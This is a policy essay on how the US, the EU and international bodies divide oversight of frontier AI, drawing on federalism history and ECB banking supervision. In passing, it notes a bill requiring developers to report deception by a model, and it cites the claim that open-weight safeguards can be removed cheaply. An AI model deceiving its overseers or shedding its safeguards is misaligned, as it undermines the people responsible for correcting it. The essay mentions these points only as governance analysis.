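Opponents feared that a government acting directly on citizens would absorb the states' remaining powers. Hamilton replied in *Federalist No. 17*, available on the website The Great Thinkers, that he could not see what would tempt national politicians to take over purely local matters. The opponents' fear proved partly justified in *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), when the Supreme Court held that the federal power over trade among the states covered wheat that a farmer grew for use on his own farm. Because courts can expand a closed list of powers by interpreting it broadly, the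 closed list that Alesina and colleagues recommend is a weaker check on a union's tasks.

### The European Union

The EU also starts from a list of powers. Under the principle of conferral in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU), it may act only where the member states have given it a power to do so, which EU lawyers call a competence. The three main grades of competence leave the member states different amounts of freedom.

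| Competence | Who may legislate | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Only the EU, unless it authorises the states | Customs duties, trade agreements, monetary policy for euro countries |
| Shared | The EU; the states as far as the EU has not acted | Single market, environment, consumer protection |
| Supporting | The states; the EU may fund and coordinate but not harmonise their laws | Education, culture, industry |

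The EU's shared competences are concurrent powers with a built-in rule for conflicts. They include the single-market power, which is the main legal basis for the EU's AI Act. National security remains the sole responsibility of each member state.

When the EU has a competence that is not exclusive, it must also satisfy subsidiarity before using it. Under the treaty, this includes being able to do better than the member states because of the action's scale or effects. Proportionality then limits the action to what its aim requires. A transparency duty might pass both tests in a case where a detailed licensing scheme would fail proportionality.

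In practice the check on subsidiarity is mostly political. If national parliaments holding at least a third of the parliaments' votes object to a proposal, the Commission must review it but can keep it if it gives reasons. The Commission withdrew a proposal on the right to strike after objections in 2012, though it denied any breach of subsidiarity. It kept its proposals for a European public prosecutor in 2013 and for new rules on workers posted abroad in 2016. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has been very reluctant to overturn laws for breaching subsidiarity.

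The EU relies on its members to carry out most of its law, but it has found ways around Hamilton's problem. A regulation binds people and firms directly, while a directive sets a result that each state must achieve and leaves the method to national law. In *Van Gend en Loos* (1963) and *Costa v ENEL* (1964), the Court of Justice established that people can rely on EU law in national courts and that it prevails over national law. A government that wants to ignore the EU may therefore have to defy its own judges, whereas Congress under the Articles had no such support from state courts.

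The EU can also penalise a member state without using an army. In October 2021 the Court of Justice ordered Poland to pay €1 million a day until it suspended a disciplinary body for judges. Poland did not pay, so the Commission deducted the money from EU funds due to Poland. Hamilton's choice between courts and armies omits this option, which works only against a member that receives something it values from the union.

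The EU is still funded by something like requisitions, since most of its budget comes from national contributions, but its members actually pay. Their contributions are a legal debt, and the budget is only around 1% of national income, so paying is cheaper than it was for the American states after a long war. The EU borrowed heavily to help its members recover from the pandemic, but Woźniakowski (2023) notes that it gained no significant new sources of revenue apart from some environmental levies.

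### Banking supervision by the European Central Bank

Banking supervision is probably the closest EU parallel to joint oversight of a few powerful companies. Until November 2014, each euro country supervised its own banks, even though a failing bank could do serious damage in neighbouring countries. The European Central Bank (ECB) then took charge of a joint system, the Single Supervisory Mechanism, under a regulation that the member states adopted unanimously in 2013.

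The ECB directly supervises the banks that count as significant. A bank normally qualifies if it meets any one of these criteria:

- its assets exceed €30 billion;
- its assets exceed 20% of its home country's annual output, and are at least €5 billion;
- it is one of the three most significant banks in its country;
- it has large cross-border activities;
- it has requested or received direct aid from the euro countries' rescue fund.

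Just over 110 banking groups have qualified in recent years, and they hold more than four-fifths of the banking assets in the participating countries. National authorities supervise the other 2,000 or so banks under the ECB's general instructions.

The criteria include a bank's importance to its national economy as well as its size. A bank with €10 billion in assets may be minor in Germany but a danger to the whole economy in Malta.

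A joint team of ECB and national staff, led by an ECB official, supervises each large bank. Decisions go through a Supervisory Board made up of a chair, a vice-chair, ECB representatives and one member from each participating country. The board drafts most decisions by simple majority. A draft takes effect unless the ECB's Governing Council, which includes the central bank governors of the euro countries, objects within ten working days at most. The arrangement combines delegation with pooling, because an independent body does the supervising and no single country can veto a decision about its own bank.

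The ECB can also take over supervision of a smaller bank from the national supervisor, on its own initiative or at that supervisor's request, when it considers this necessary to keep standards high and consistent. In 2019 it took over supervision of PNB Banka, a small Latvian bank, at the Latvian regulator's request, and that August it declared the bank failing or likely to fail.

Without this right, dividing oversight by size would be much riskier. Any threshold misclassifies some firms, and a small bank can become dangerous before anyone updates the list. A threshold for AI models would have the same problems, and they would probably be worse, because a computing budget is a poorer guide to the harm a model can do than a balance sheet is to the harm a bank can do.

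Landeskreditbank Baden-Württemberg, a large German public development bank, challenged the division, arguing that its low risk made national supervision sufficient. The Court of Justice rejected the argument in 2019, holding that the ECB has exclusive competence for the supervisory tasks in the regulation and that national authorities help it carry them out for smaller banks. In law, then, the member states have transferred the supervision of all banks to the joint system, which assigns the routine work on small ones to national authorities.

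Other powers are divided differently. The ECB grants and withdraws licences for small banks as well as large ones. It can fine a significant bank for breaking EU rules that apply directly, but for a breach of national law it generally has to ask the national authority to open a case. National authorities remain responsible for consumer protection. All supervised banks pay fees to cover the ECB's costs, so its supervision does not depend on annual contributions from governments.

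The system is weak where joint decisions leave national governments to pay. In June 2017 the ECB declared that Veneto Banca and Banca Popolare di Vicenza were failing. The EU's separate authority for winding up banks decided that the public interest did not require it to step in. Italy then closed them under its own law and committed about €4.8 billion in cash, plus guarantees of up to €12 billion. The cost fell mainly on Italian taxpayers even though supervision was joint. A joint body with the power to stop an AI model would raise the same question of who pays, in this case to compensate the model's customers.

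### Do unions need an outside threat?

In 1964 the political scientist William Riker argued that federations begin with a bargain between politicians who want to extend their control without conquest and others who agree to give up some independence. Both accept it because of a military or diplomatic threat, or an opportunity for joint aggression. If he was right, governments would be unlikely to share strong powers over AI until they felt threatened.

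The American case fits fairly well. The states formed their confederation during a war with Britain, and Hamilton complains in his essay that Britain still held posts on American territory and that Spain had closed the Mississippi. But Woźniakowski, who builds on Riker's theory, attributes the federal power to tax to a threat from within. To pay their large war debts, the states imposed taxes that averaged three or four times those of the colonial period. In 1786 and 1787, Daniel Shays led an armed revolt against such taxes in Massachusetts. Leaders elsewhere feared that it would spread, and news of it helped persuade George Washington to attend the Philadelphia convention.

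The two threats are hard to separate because Washington also expected Britain to take advantage of the unrest. His letters therefore support Woźniakowski's account of what set off the change, but they don't rule out Riker's military threat.

European history is harder for Riker's theory to explain. Six countries signed a treaty for a common European army in 1952, when they feared the Soviet Union, and the French parliament rejected it in 1954. The same countries integrated their coal, steel and general trade instead. A defender of Riker could reply that NATO and American troops already protected them. That is plausible, but it makes the theory difficult to refute, because threats are so common that a historian can find one near the founding of almost any union.

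An economic crisis led the euro countries to pool banking supervision. In June 2012 their leaders agreed that their rescue fund could put money directly into troubled banks, but only after a joint supervisor was in place. Governments that might have to pay wanted control over the banks, and those with weak banks wanted the money. They bargained under threat, though the threat was economic rather than military. The crisis did not lead to an EU power to tax, however, and Woźniakowski concludes that a debt crisis may be necessary for such a power but is not sufficient. He studied one successful case in depth, which is too little to show that a debt crisis is necessary.

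It seems safer to loosen Riker's claim and say that governments give up power when they fear a common danger that none of them can handle alone, which can be economic or internal. Fear also does not reliably hold a union together. The American states became less willing to pay once the war was over, although even the war had not guaranteed compliance, since they paid only 15% in 1780 and 1781.

### Which lessons hold up?

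The cases most strongly support giving a central body direct authority over whoever can cause the harm, or at least having national courts enforce its rules. The United States moved to direct authority, the EU developed enforcement through national courts, and the ECB has direct authority over large banks. It is less clear how much of the American improvement came from direct authority and how much from new revenue, since the two were introduced together.

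The import duty shows the danger of requiring unanimity to correct a design fault. The EU also needs unanimity to amend its treaties, but it created the ECB's supervisory role without amending them, because a clause agreed two decades earlier allowed the member states to give the ECB specific supervisory tasks by a unanimous vote. The founders of a joint AI body could likewise include powers for later use in its founding agreement, though each government would have to accept from the start that these powers might be used.

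Historians disagree more about whether the Confederation had to be replaced. A critical History Cooperative review of Johnson's book argues that Congress would soon have obtained its import duty under the Articles, and that it would have raised enough revenue. On this view, a small group of nationalists who had wanted a consolidated government since 1776 used the fiscal trouble to get one. Nobody can check what would have happened, and New York had just vetoed the duty. But the other twelve states had agreed to it, so a much smaller reform than a new constitution might have been enough.

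*The Articles of Confederation Shows the Need for Direct Taxation*, an article in *Economic Affairs*, treats Congress's difficulty in raising money as an advantage of the system rather than a failure. Another History Cooperative article describes how state legislatures in the 1780s delayed and reduced taxes, and how some let people pay in farm produce. The delegates at Philadelphia wanted to rescue the economy from these legislatures. The delegates' critics did not accept that the states had to give up their main economic powers to a government that ordinary people would find harder to influence.

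This dispute is about values as well as facts, because a state that withheld money from Congress might have been giving its voters the relief they wanted. The payment record shows that Congress could not rely on requisitions, but not that it deserved all the money it requested. Similarly, a government that refuses to apply a joint AI rule may be free riding on its neighbours' caution, or it may be responding to citizens who think the rule is wrong.

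## How do the European Union and the United States divide AI oversight internally?

In both the European Union and the United States, the central government and the states already share oversight of frontier AI. A single EU law, the AI Act, assigns nearly every enforcement task to either the Commission or the member states. The US Congress has passed no comparable law. Three American states regulate frontier developers, the White House has been pressing states to regulate less, and Congress is arguing over which state laws should remain in force.

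### The EU: one supervisor for models, 27 states for products

The AI Act distinguishes between models and systems. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build products on it. A system is the product people use, such as a chatbot. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties of companies that put general-purpose models on the market, and its AI Office carries out the enforcement. National market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale in their own countries, supervise most systems.

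If an American developer sells a German company access to its model, and the German company uses it to build a program that ranks job applicants, the two companies answer to different authorities. Article 75 of the EU AI Act covers cases that fall between those authorities' responsibilities.

| Case | Who acts |
|---|---|
| The model breaks the rules | AI Office |
| The German company's program breaks the rules | German authority |
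| The German authority cannot finish its investigation without information about the model | German authority, which asks the AI Office to get the information |
| The American developer sells its own ranking program, built on its own model | AI Office, with some exceptions |
| A company builds a general chatbot on somebody else's model, and employers could use it to rank applicants | National authority, together with the AI Office |

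The German authority has no power over the American developer, so it could be unable to proceed without the AI Office's help. The Office must reply within 30 days, but the Office itself decides which information is relevant.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that the EU adopted in 2026, moved more of this work to the EU level. It gave the AI Office sole oversight of most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines. National authorities kept some sensitive areas, including policing, border control, the courts and finance. Since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell chatbots built on their own models, they now deal mainly with the AI Office. National authorities matter more to the many companies that build on other firms' models.

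The Omnibus also postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as the ranking program, until December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, those duties start in August 2028. Until these duties apply, national authorities mostly enforce the Act's bans and transparency rules, while the Commission has had its full powers over models since 2 August 2026.

The Commission can request information from companies, as it did in late August. Each request must give its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and the Commission can fine a company that answers falsely. If documents are not enough, the Commission can evaluate the model. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

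Member states can impose the largest fines. They can fine a company up to 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million for using AI for a banned purpose, such as social scoring, while the Commission can fine model developers up to 3% or €15 million. The national limit for most other breaches by the makers and users of AI systems is also 3% or €15 million.

### What the member states still decide together

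Each member state has one seat on the AI Board, which advises the Commission and helps national authorities act consistently. The Commission must consult the Board before it evaluates a model, but the Board has no vote on whether to fine the developer or withdraw the model. In Hooghe and Marks's terms, the EU has delegated much power over models and pooled little of it. By contrast, national supervisors help draft the European Central Bank's decisions on large banks.

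A scientific panel of independent experts also advises the AI Office. It can send the Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU or belongs in the most strictly regulated class, models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The Commission can also add a model trained with less computation, either on its own initiative or after an alert. This power is similar to the ECB's right to take over supervision of a small bank, and it partly makes up for computing power being a weak measure of danger. Member states can also call on the panel's experts for their own investigations, which helps governments that cannot hire enough specialists.

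The Act has a rule for conflicts between member states over AI systems. If the German authority bans the ranking program, it must tell the Commission and the other states. If nobody objects within three months, the ban stands and the other states must act on it too. If another state or the Commission objects, the Commission decides within six months whether the ban was justified. Its decision binds everyone, so Germany would have to lift a ban that the Commission rejected.

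The Act also largely prevents member states from adopting stricter rules on the matters it covers, though they may still pass employment laws that protect workers better. A government that finds the Act's rules for AI models too weak therefore has to persuade the rest of the EU to change them.

### Three American states with similar laws

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. All three require developers to publish a safety report when they release a new model and to tell the state about critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The laws define large developers by annual revenue, and California and New York set the threshold at $500 million.

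The differences are mostly in the details. The comparison of reporting times, filings and penalties below draws on the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a critical incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Ownership details filed with the state | No | Yes | Yes |
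| Highest penalty per violation | $1 million | $3 million for repeat violations | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect in January 2027 | Enacted in 2026 |

*Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance* (Beier and MacCarthy, 2026) describes Illinois's audit requirement as the first of its kind. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the Illinois law. California and Illinois also protect employees who report safety problems.

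A developer can comply with all of these laws at once. If it reports every incident within 72 hours, it meets all three deadlines, and an audit for Illinois does not violate any California rule. California's SB 53 also preempts local regulation by barring cities and counties from adopting new rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

### Pressure without a statute

The Trump administration has tried to restrain state AI laws without waiting for Congress. In December 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for certain leftover federal broadband money. Broadband Breakfast reported that in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main consumer protection agency, sought comments on a statement that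 federal law already overrides some conflicting state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to override state law.

EPIC's argument about the president is strong because an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The FTC's theory is harder to dismiss completely, but the agency would still need a federal law that conflicts with the state's.

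Federal pressure can weaken or stop state laws without legal preemption, though. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on AI used in important decisions about people, such as hiring. After xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and the Justice Department sued, the state replaced it with a weaker law before any court had ruled. Utah's HB 286 would have placed duties similar to California's on frontier developers. In February, the White House wrote to the state senate's majority leader that the bill was "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Neither case proves that federal pressure was decisive, since both states also had local reasons for hesitating.

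### From a three-year freeze to a federal minimum

Congress has considered preemption several times. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

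The draft would have stopped states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of an AI model, but left them free to regulate how companies deploy and use AI. The Future of Privacy Forum expected the clause to affect the three frontier laws most, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) agreed that it could displace those laws. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 203 state legislators, including 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, soon asked Congress to drop the clause.

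Obernolte and Trahan then turned the frontier part into a separate bill, which they introduced on 23 July. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sorts developers into three size classes. Developers in each class also have the duties of the smaller classes.

| Developer | Test | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | A safety report with each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
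| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in three years | A published safety framework, a yearly audit, registration |
| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending in three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, which reports at least every six months |

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the rules and receive the reports. The commerce secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

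The bill would let states help enforce it. A state attorney general could opt in to receive incident reports and could sue a developer for up to $1 million per violation per day. If the US attorney general sued over a violation, a state could not start its own case over it while the federal case was pending, and any case the state had already brought would be suspended. The state could resume that case if a court dismissed the federal one without settling the matter. This concurrent power, with its clear rule for conflicts, would let all 50 states enforce the same federal duties when the federal government does not.

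States would still lose the power to set their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. The bill's preemption clause is narrower than the draft's but, unlike the draft's, has no end date. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI called the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft in a statement on Capitol Releases.

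The clause bars "new substantive obligations" but doesn't make clear whether "new" exempts laws that states passed before the federal act. If it doesn't, California would have to stop enforcing its rules as soon as the bill became law, even though the under secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks.

The ban on state incident reporting covers all AI models, but the federal reporting duty covers only models above 10^26 operations. A state therefore could not demand incident reports about a smaller model with dangerous hacking skills, and federal law would not require them either. The under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. A power like the EU's to add individual models would fill this gap.

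*Congress moves at tech pace* criticises the bill for dropping the draft's whistleblower protection. An employee who reported an incident to the under secretary could lose their job for it. California's and Illinois's protections might survive, because retaliation against employees is not one of the three areas in which states would lose power.

By December 2026 neither proposal had become law. The Great American AI Act was still a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act was before the House Energy and Commerce Committee as of September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. Democrats won both chambers in November. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's rewritten version would leave stricter state laws in force, expand incident reporting, and require disclosures and audits when AI systems help to build new models. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Bills expire at the end of each Congress,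 so any version not passed by early January will have to start again.

### OpenAI's plan for "reverse federalism"

In a June 2026 blueprint, OpenAI proposed what it calls "reverse federalism," in which states develop and refine common rules and Congress then turns them into national law. Once the federal framework is in place, Congress would preempt state laws on the same frontier risks. States could still experiment in areas such as protecting young people, electricity and AI education.

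CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but could not block their release. OpenAI argues that the federal government is better placed to evaluate models than a private company, because it has classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear weapons. This is also an argument against leaving the work to a state government.

In its commentary on the plan, the Institute for Security and Technology is mainly concerned that if Congress preempts state laws first, working laws will disappear before the federal system can replace them. Congress can preempt state laws with one sentence, but methods for measuring loss of control and a certified group of assessors do not exist yet. The institute also expects years of litigation over which state laws address "the same frontier safety risks" unless Congress defines the phrase precisely.

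OpenAI says that preemption should come after the federal framework, so the two positions are closer than they look. They differ on what counts as having a framework. A statute could exist for years before CAISI had the staff to carry it out. Congress could avoid this gap by preempting each state duty only once the matching federal duty is operating, but the FRONTIER Act as introduced does not do this.

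### Are fifty rulebooks a real danger?

The case for one national rule is strongest for the model itself. A company can adapt a hiring program to each state's law fairly easily, but it trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere. If one state demanded a change in training, the whole country would get the changed model, including people who had no vote in that state. This is the self-government argument against letting one member make a decision that has large effects on the others. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes a supporter of the bill who wants uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork".

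The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, supports this case with numbers. It counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, and estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. As Broadband Breakfast noted, the estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions. About $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue that the group attributes to faster AI adoption. The count covers AI legislation of every kind, while only three states have comprehensive laws on frontier developers. At a debate in December, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave a more convincing example of conflicting duties, but from online child safety. Some laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the data they would need to do so.

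States have arguably been useful laboratories. The federal draft of June copied California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, and the July bill changed it to 72 hours, as in New York and Illinois. The July bill also added registration, which both of those states require, and required developers to report deception by a model, as the state laws already did. Federal lawmakers could therefore borrow from existing laws within weeks, but the states could not yet offer evidence that any of these rules prevents accidents, because California's law had been in force for less than a year.

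The states have also acted where the federal government has not. Without their laws, frontier developers in the United States would have had no general legal duty in 2026 to publish a safety framework or report a dangerous incident. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, said at the same debate that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, as Keith reported. He still opposed broad preemption. His position is consistent if state action is a substitute for missing federal action, and it suggests that preemption should depend on whether the federal rules work.

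Beier and MacCarthy propose a compromise in which federal law alone governs catastrophic risks from biological weapons and cyberattacks. States would keep authority over consumer protection and privacy, and the right to hear lawsuits over harm. This would remove much of the purpose of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, but the compromise would be worthwhile if the federal rules were at least as strong.

A common minimum fits the present evidence better. The existing state laws are similar enough that a developer can follow the strictest one, so letting them stand does little harm for now. The harm would grow if states began to demand incompatible changes to models, but Congress could preempt those laws specifically. Under Trahan's version, a state law with faster reporting but no audits would be stricter than the federal law in some ways and weaker in others, so it would be easier to compare the two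 duty by duty than to rank them as a whole.

### What each union centralised first

The EU first set common standards for models, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The EU had the legal authority to do this because it can legislate for the single market, where 27 sets of rules for one model would obstruct trade. The Commission also needed only one expert staff to oversee a small number of developers. It probably helped that most of these developers are American. With the partial exception of France, the home of Mistral, no member state had to give up authority over a leading company of its own.

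The US federal government had the power to stop a model before the country had any national safety standard. The Commerce Department could act against Fable 5 because Congress had given it export-control powers for other purposes. LawAI, a legal research institute, objects to improvising with powers that were not designed for frontier AI and that give the company no fair hearing. The executive branch also controls classified information and weapons expertise, so national security is the part of AI oversight that Washington can most easily take over without a new law.

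The federal government left standards to the states, and California was well placed to set them because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters there. California has the direct authority over companies that Hamilton wanted for the Union. A federal minimum would apply basic standards to developers based elsewhere and still let California set stricter ones, which France cannot do under the AI Act.

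## How does AI oversight across borders differ from shared authority inside a union of states?

California can fine a developer because its courts have power over companies that do business there, and the European Commission can because 27 governments have agreed to treat its decisions as law. An AI body created by several independent countries would start with no such authority. One likely member owns most of the world's AI computing power, and people can copy the product the body would oversee and send it abroad within hours.

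### Members that can leave

An international AI body would have no police, no power to tax and no court whose judgments every member enforces. It could only ask governments to apply its decisions, as Congress asked the states to do under the Articles of Confederation, and a government that disliked a decision could leave. EU members can leave too, as the United Kingdom did in 2020, but they give up their place in the single market, while a country that left an AI body would lose only the benefits that body provided.

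Anton Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* describes the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme as far more effective than many other efforts against nuclear proliferation. It targeted one risk from one country, China and Russia joined, and Iran mostly complied. The United States still left in 2018, and no court could stop it.

Some shared powers survive a member's departure better than others. If ten governments write the same threshold for frontier models into their national laws and one of them leaves, the other nine still have it. A joint order to stop a model has little effect if the government of the country where the developer has its headquarters refuses to enforce it. The body would also need money that no member could withhold. It could charge the companies it examines, as the ECB does, but governments would first have to make the fees compulsory.

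### One member with most of the computing power

The United States dominates AI in a way that no single state dominates the EU or the US. Germany has less than a fifth of the EU's population, and California has about an eighth of America's. The table shows three measures of computing power.

| Measure | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| New AI computing power, by country supplied | 2022 to June 2026 | about 72% | under 10% |
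| Performance of AI supercomputers, by location | March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| AI computing hubs, by nationality of the company | 2026 | 87 hubs | 39 hubs |

The first row is an estimate by the research group Epoch AI, reported in Banyan Hill's investment newsletter *Chart of the Week*. The second comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and the third from an Oxford University report cited in GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t*. European companies run only six hubs.

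China received about 18% of the world's AI chips by number, but those chips were weaker. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts China's share at around 11% when measured by electrical power. Epoch estimates that the American share of new computing power rose from 60–63% a year between 2022 and 2024 to 78% in the first half of 2026.

These figures are a problem for any voting rule. If every member of the United Nations had one vote, the United States would have about half a percent of the votes. Ninety-seven countries, none with a leading developer, could adopt a rule that only American and Chinese companies would have to follow. The United States would be unlikely to join or obey such a body.

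Weighting votes by computing power has the opposite problem. With 72% of the votes, the United States could pass anything by a two-thirds majority on its own. It would still have nearly 70% in 2031 if, as Europe 2031 assumes, China's share rises to about 15%, with Europe at around 5% and the rest of the world at around 11%.

A double majority, like the EU's, would require most members to agree and those members to hold most of the computing power. The United States could no longer decide alone, but it could block any proposal. China would have no veto and would presumably demand one. If both had a veto, the body would need both to agree on every contested question, which is close to the unanimity that Hooghe and Marks score as zero pooling. Binding votes therefore look realistic mainly on matters where neither power would much mind being outvoted, such as the format of an incident report.

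Private ownership also complicates giving governments votes in proportion to their computing power, because a few companies own most of the chips. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

### One developer, several jurisdictions

A developer can train a model in one country, store the weights in a second and serve customers in all the others. If those places were American states, federal courts could reach every part of the business. Across national borders, each government can reach only the part in its own territory, unless it finds a way to apply its law abroad.

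According to a Wall Street Journal report cited in NDTV's *How AI Is Rewriting The Global Technology Order*, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, legally uses 36,000 advanced chips in Malaysia through a cloud company, despite American limits on exporting such chips to China. China has authority over ByteDance, Malaysia over the data centre, and the United States over the export of the chips. None of them could inspect the whole operation without help from the others.

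Governments deal with this by applying their laws to conduct or companies abroad. The EU's AI Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. American export controls can apply to American technology in other countries, and in June 2026 they cut off foreign users' access to two Anthropic models.

Such powers tend to grow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) describes how the American chip controls of October 2022 first covered a narrow range of products. Smuggling and legal workarounds followed, and within about two years the Biden administration had written a rule that covered large data centres, chip exports and the use of frontier models around the world. The Trump administration withdrew that rule in 2025.

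If two governments give a developer opposite orders, no higher court can settle the conflict. They could still agree in advance on who leads on each kind of case, much as the AI Act divides work between the AI Office and national authorities. The developer's home government might lead on training, the country hosting the data centre on physical security, and each country on sales within its borders. This would require no votes and little money, but it wouldn't stop a developer from moving its training to a country with laxer rules. In United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns of this danger. He thinks a single global regulator is unlikely and proposes that countries recognise each other's core safety standards instead.

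Lancieri expects governments to face both this kind of evasion and the burden of many different sets of rules. Those pressures could lead countries with similar interests to form clubs, though he also expects their differences to push them back towards acting alone. A club is easier to run than a global body, but it may not include Malaysia, where the data centre is.

### How long can a joint restriction hold?

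In 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by roughly four months. The gap varies by task, so it is only a rough guide to when a particular dangerous ability will spread.

Joint restrictions on closed models achieve less when open models soon catch up. Suppose a new closed model is very good at finding security flaws, and an open model matches it four months later. If governments take three months to agree on limiting access to the closed model, they gain one month before the open model catches up. A single government that acted within a week would gain almost four.

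They could gain more time by restricting open models as well, but Chinese companies publish many of the best ones, so the Chinese government would have to agree. No one can recall every copy of a published model, and Ball notes that people who have the weights can often remove its safeguards with very little computing power.

Closed models may not stay closed either. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it's entirely possible that the Chinese government is stealing weights from American companies. He doesn't prove it, but if he is right, some of the people a restriction is meant to stop already have the model.

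The short lag matters less for rules on how developers work. Duties to test models and guard their weights against theft apply again at every release, however fast the last model spread. This is a reason for governments to put their limited diplomatic effort into common duties before attempting joint bans on particular models.

### Testing partners who are also rivals

The United States and China would each worry that the other could use access to its models to prepare for war. Germany has no such worry about other member states when ECB staff inspect a German bank's books. Leicht argues that to check compliance with a common AI standard, outsiders would need access to model weights and training processes, or to the confidential institutions that oversee them. Even a model's size and the computing power used to train it may be worth hiding.

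Leicht adds that governments have successfully harmonised civil technologies when they could avoid sharing information that mattered to their security. This may not be possible with AI, which would make an AI agreement more like a disarmament treaty. Such treaties are hard to enforce, and governments have usually agreed to them only in dire situations.

Companies also have commercial secrets to protect. Ball points out that they fear antitrust investigations if they share safety information directly with one another, and that they may not trust a government with it. He prefers a neutral private intermediary and cites an information-sharing agreement that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, announced in March 2025.

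Governments can reduce the problem by keeping the most sensitive tests at home and sharing only the results. The other members must then trust results they did not produce. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways outsiders can verify and audit. If so, members could share more than trust alone would allow, though the verification methods would have to satisfy intelligence agencies as well as scientists.

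### Treaties that age before they take effect

A union can revise its rules through institutions that already exist. The European Commission can change the AI Act's computing threshold itself, unless the European Parliament or the member states object. A change to an ordinary treaty has to go back to every government, and often to every parliament.

Leicht thinks slowness is only part of the problem, because governments also keep changing their minds about what kind of policy issue AI is. The EU began the AI Act as technical consumer-market regulation. As AI became more prominent, it turned into a question of economic policy and security. Ministers and heads of government took over from officials whose early compromises they had little reason to respect, and the law nearly failed. An international negotiation might have to survive several such changes.

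NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes a single framework agreement with annexes that governments would negotiate and carry out. The technical parts could then change while the main text stayed fixed. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer works similarly. A two-thirds majority can tighten limits on chemicals the treaty already covers, and the change binds every member country without new ratification. Adding a new group of chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

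An AI treaty could likewise let members update tests and thresholds by vote but require ratification for any new power. This would help the treaty keep up with the technology. It would do less about Leicht's other problem, since a government that has changed its view of AI may want a different treaty altogether.

### Markets, chips and cloud services

A joint body without courts could still make its rules hard for developers to ignore, because developers need chips, data centres and customers, and governments have some control over access to all three.

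Chips look like the strongest lever because so few companies can make them. According to the research institute Stanford HAI (2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost every leading AI chip. Ball thinks American chip controls worked reasonably well against China, but he expects any such control to stop working eventually, because it gives the target country a reason to build its own chip industry. He also found that the agency enforcing the controls was short of money and used outdated computers.

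America's allies could in theory use their supply of chips as leverage over the United States. Forethought, a research group, discusses a bargain in which they keep supplying chips and the United States keeps giving them access to frontier AI. It worries that the United States might back out once its AI was powerful enough, and it raises the idea of kill switches that would let allies destroy American data centres in response. The group says this is far outside what politicians would now consider. Taiwan also relies on American support for its defence, so it would be reluctant to threaten the United States.

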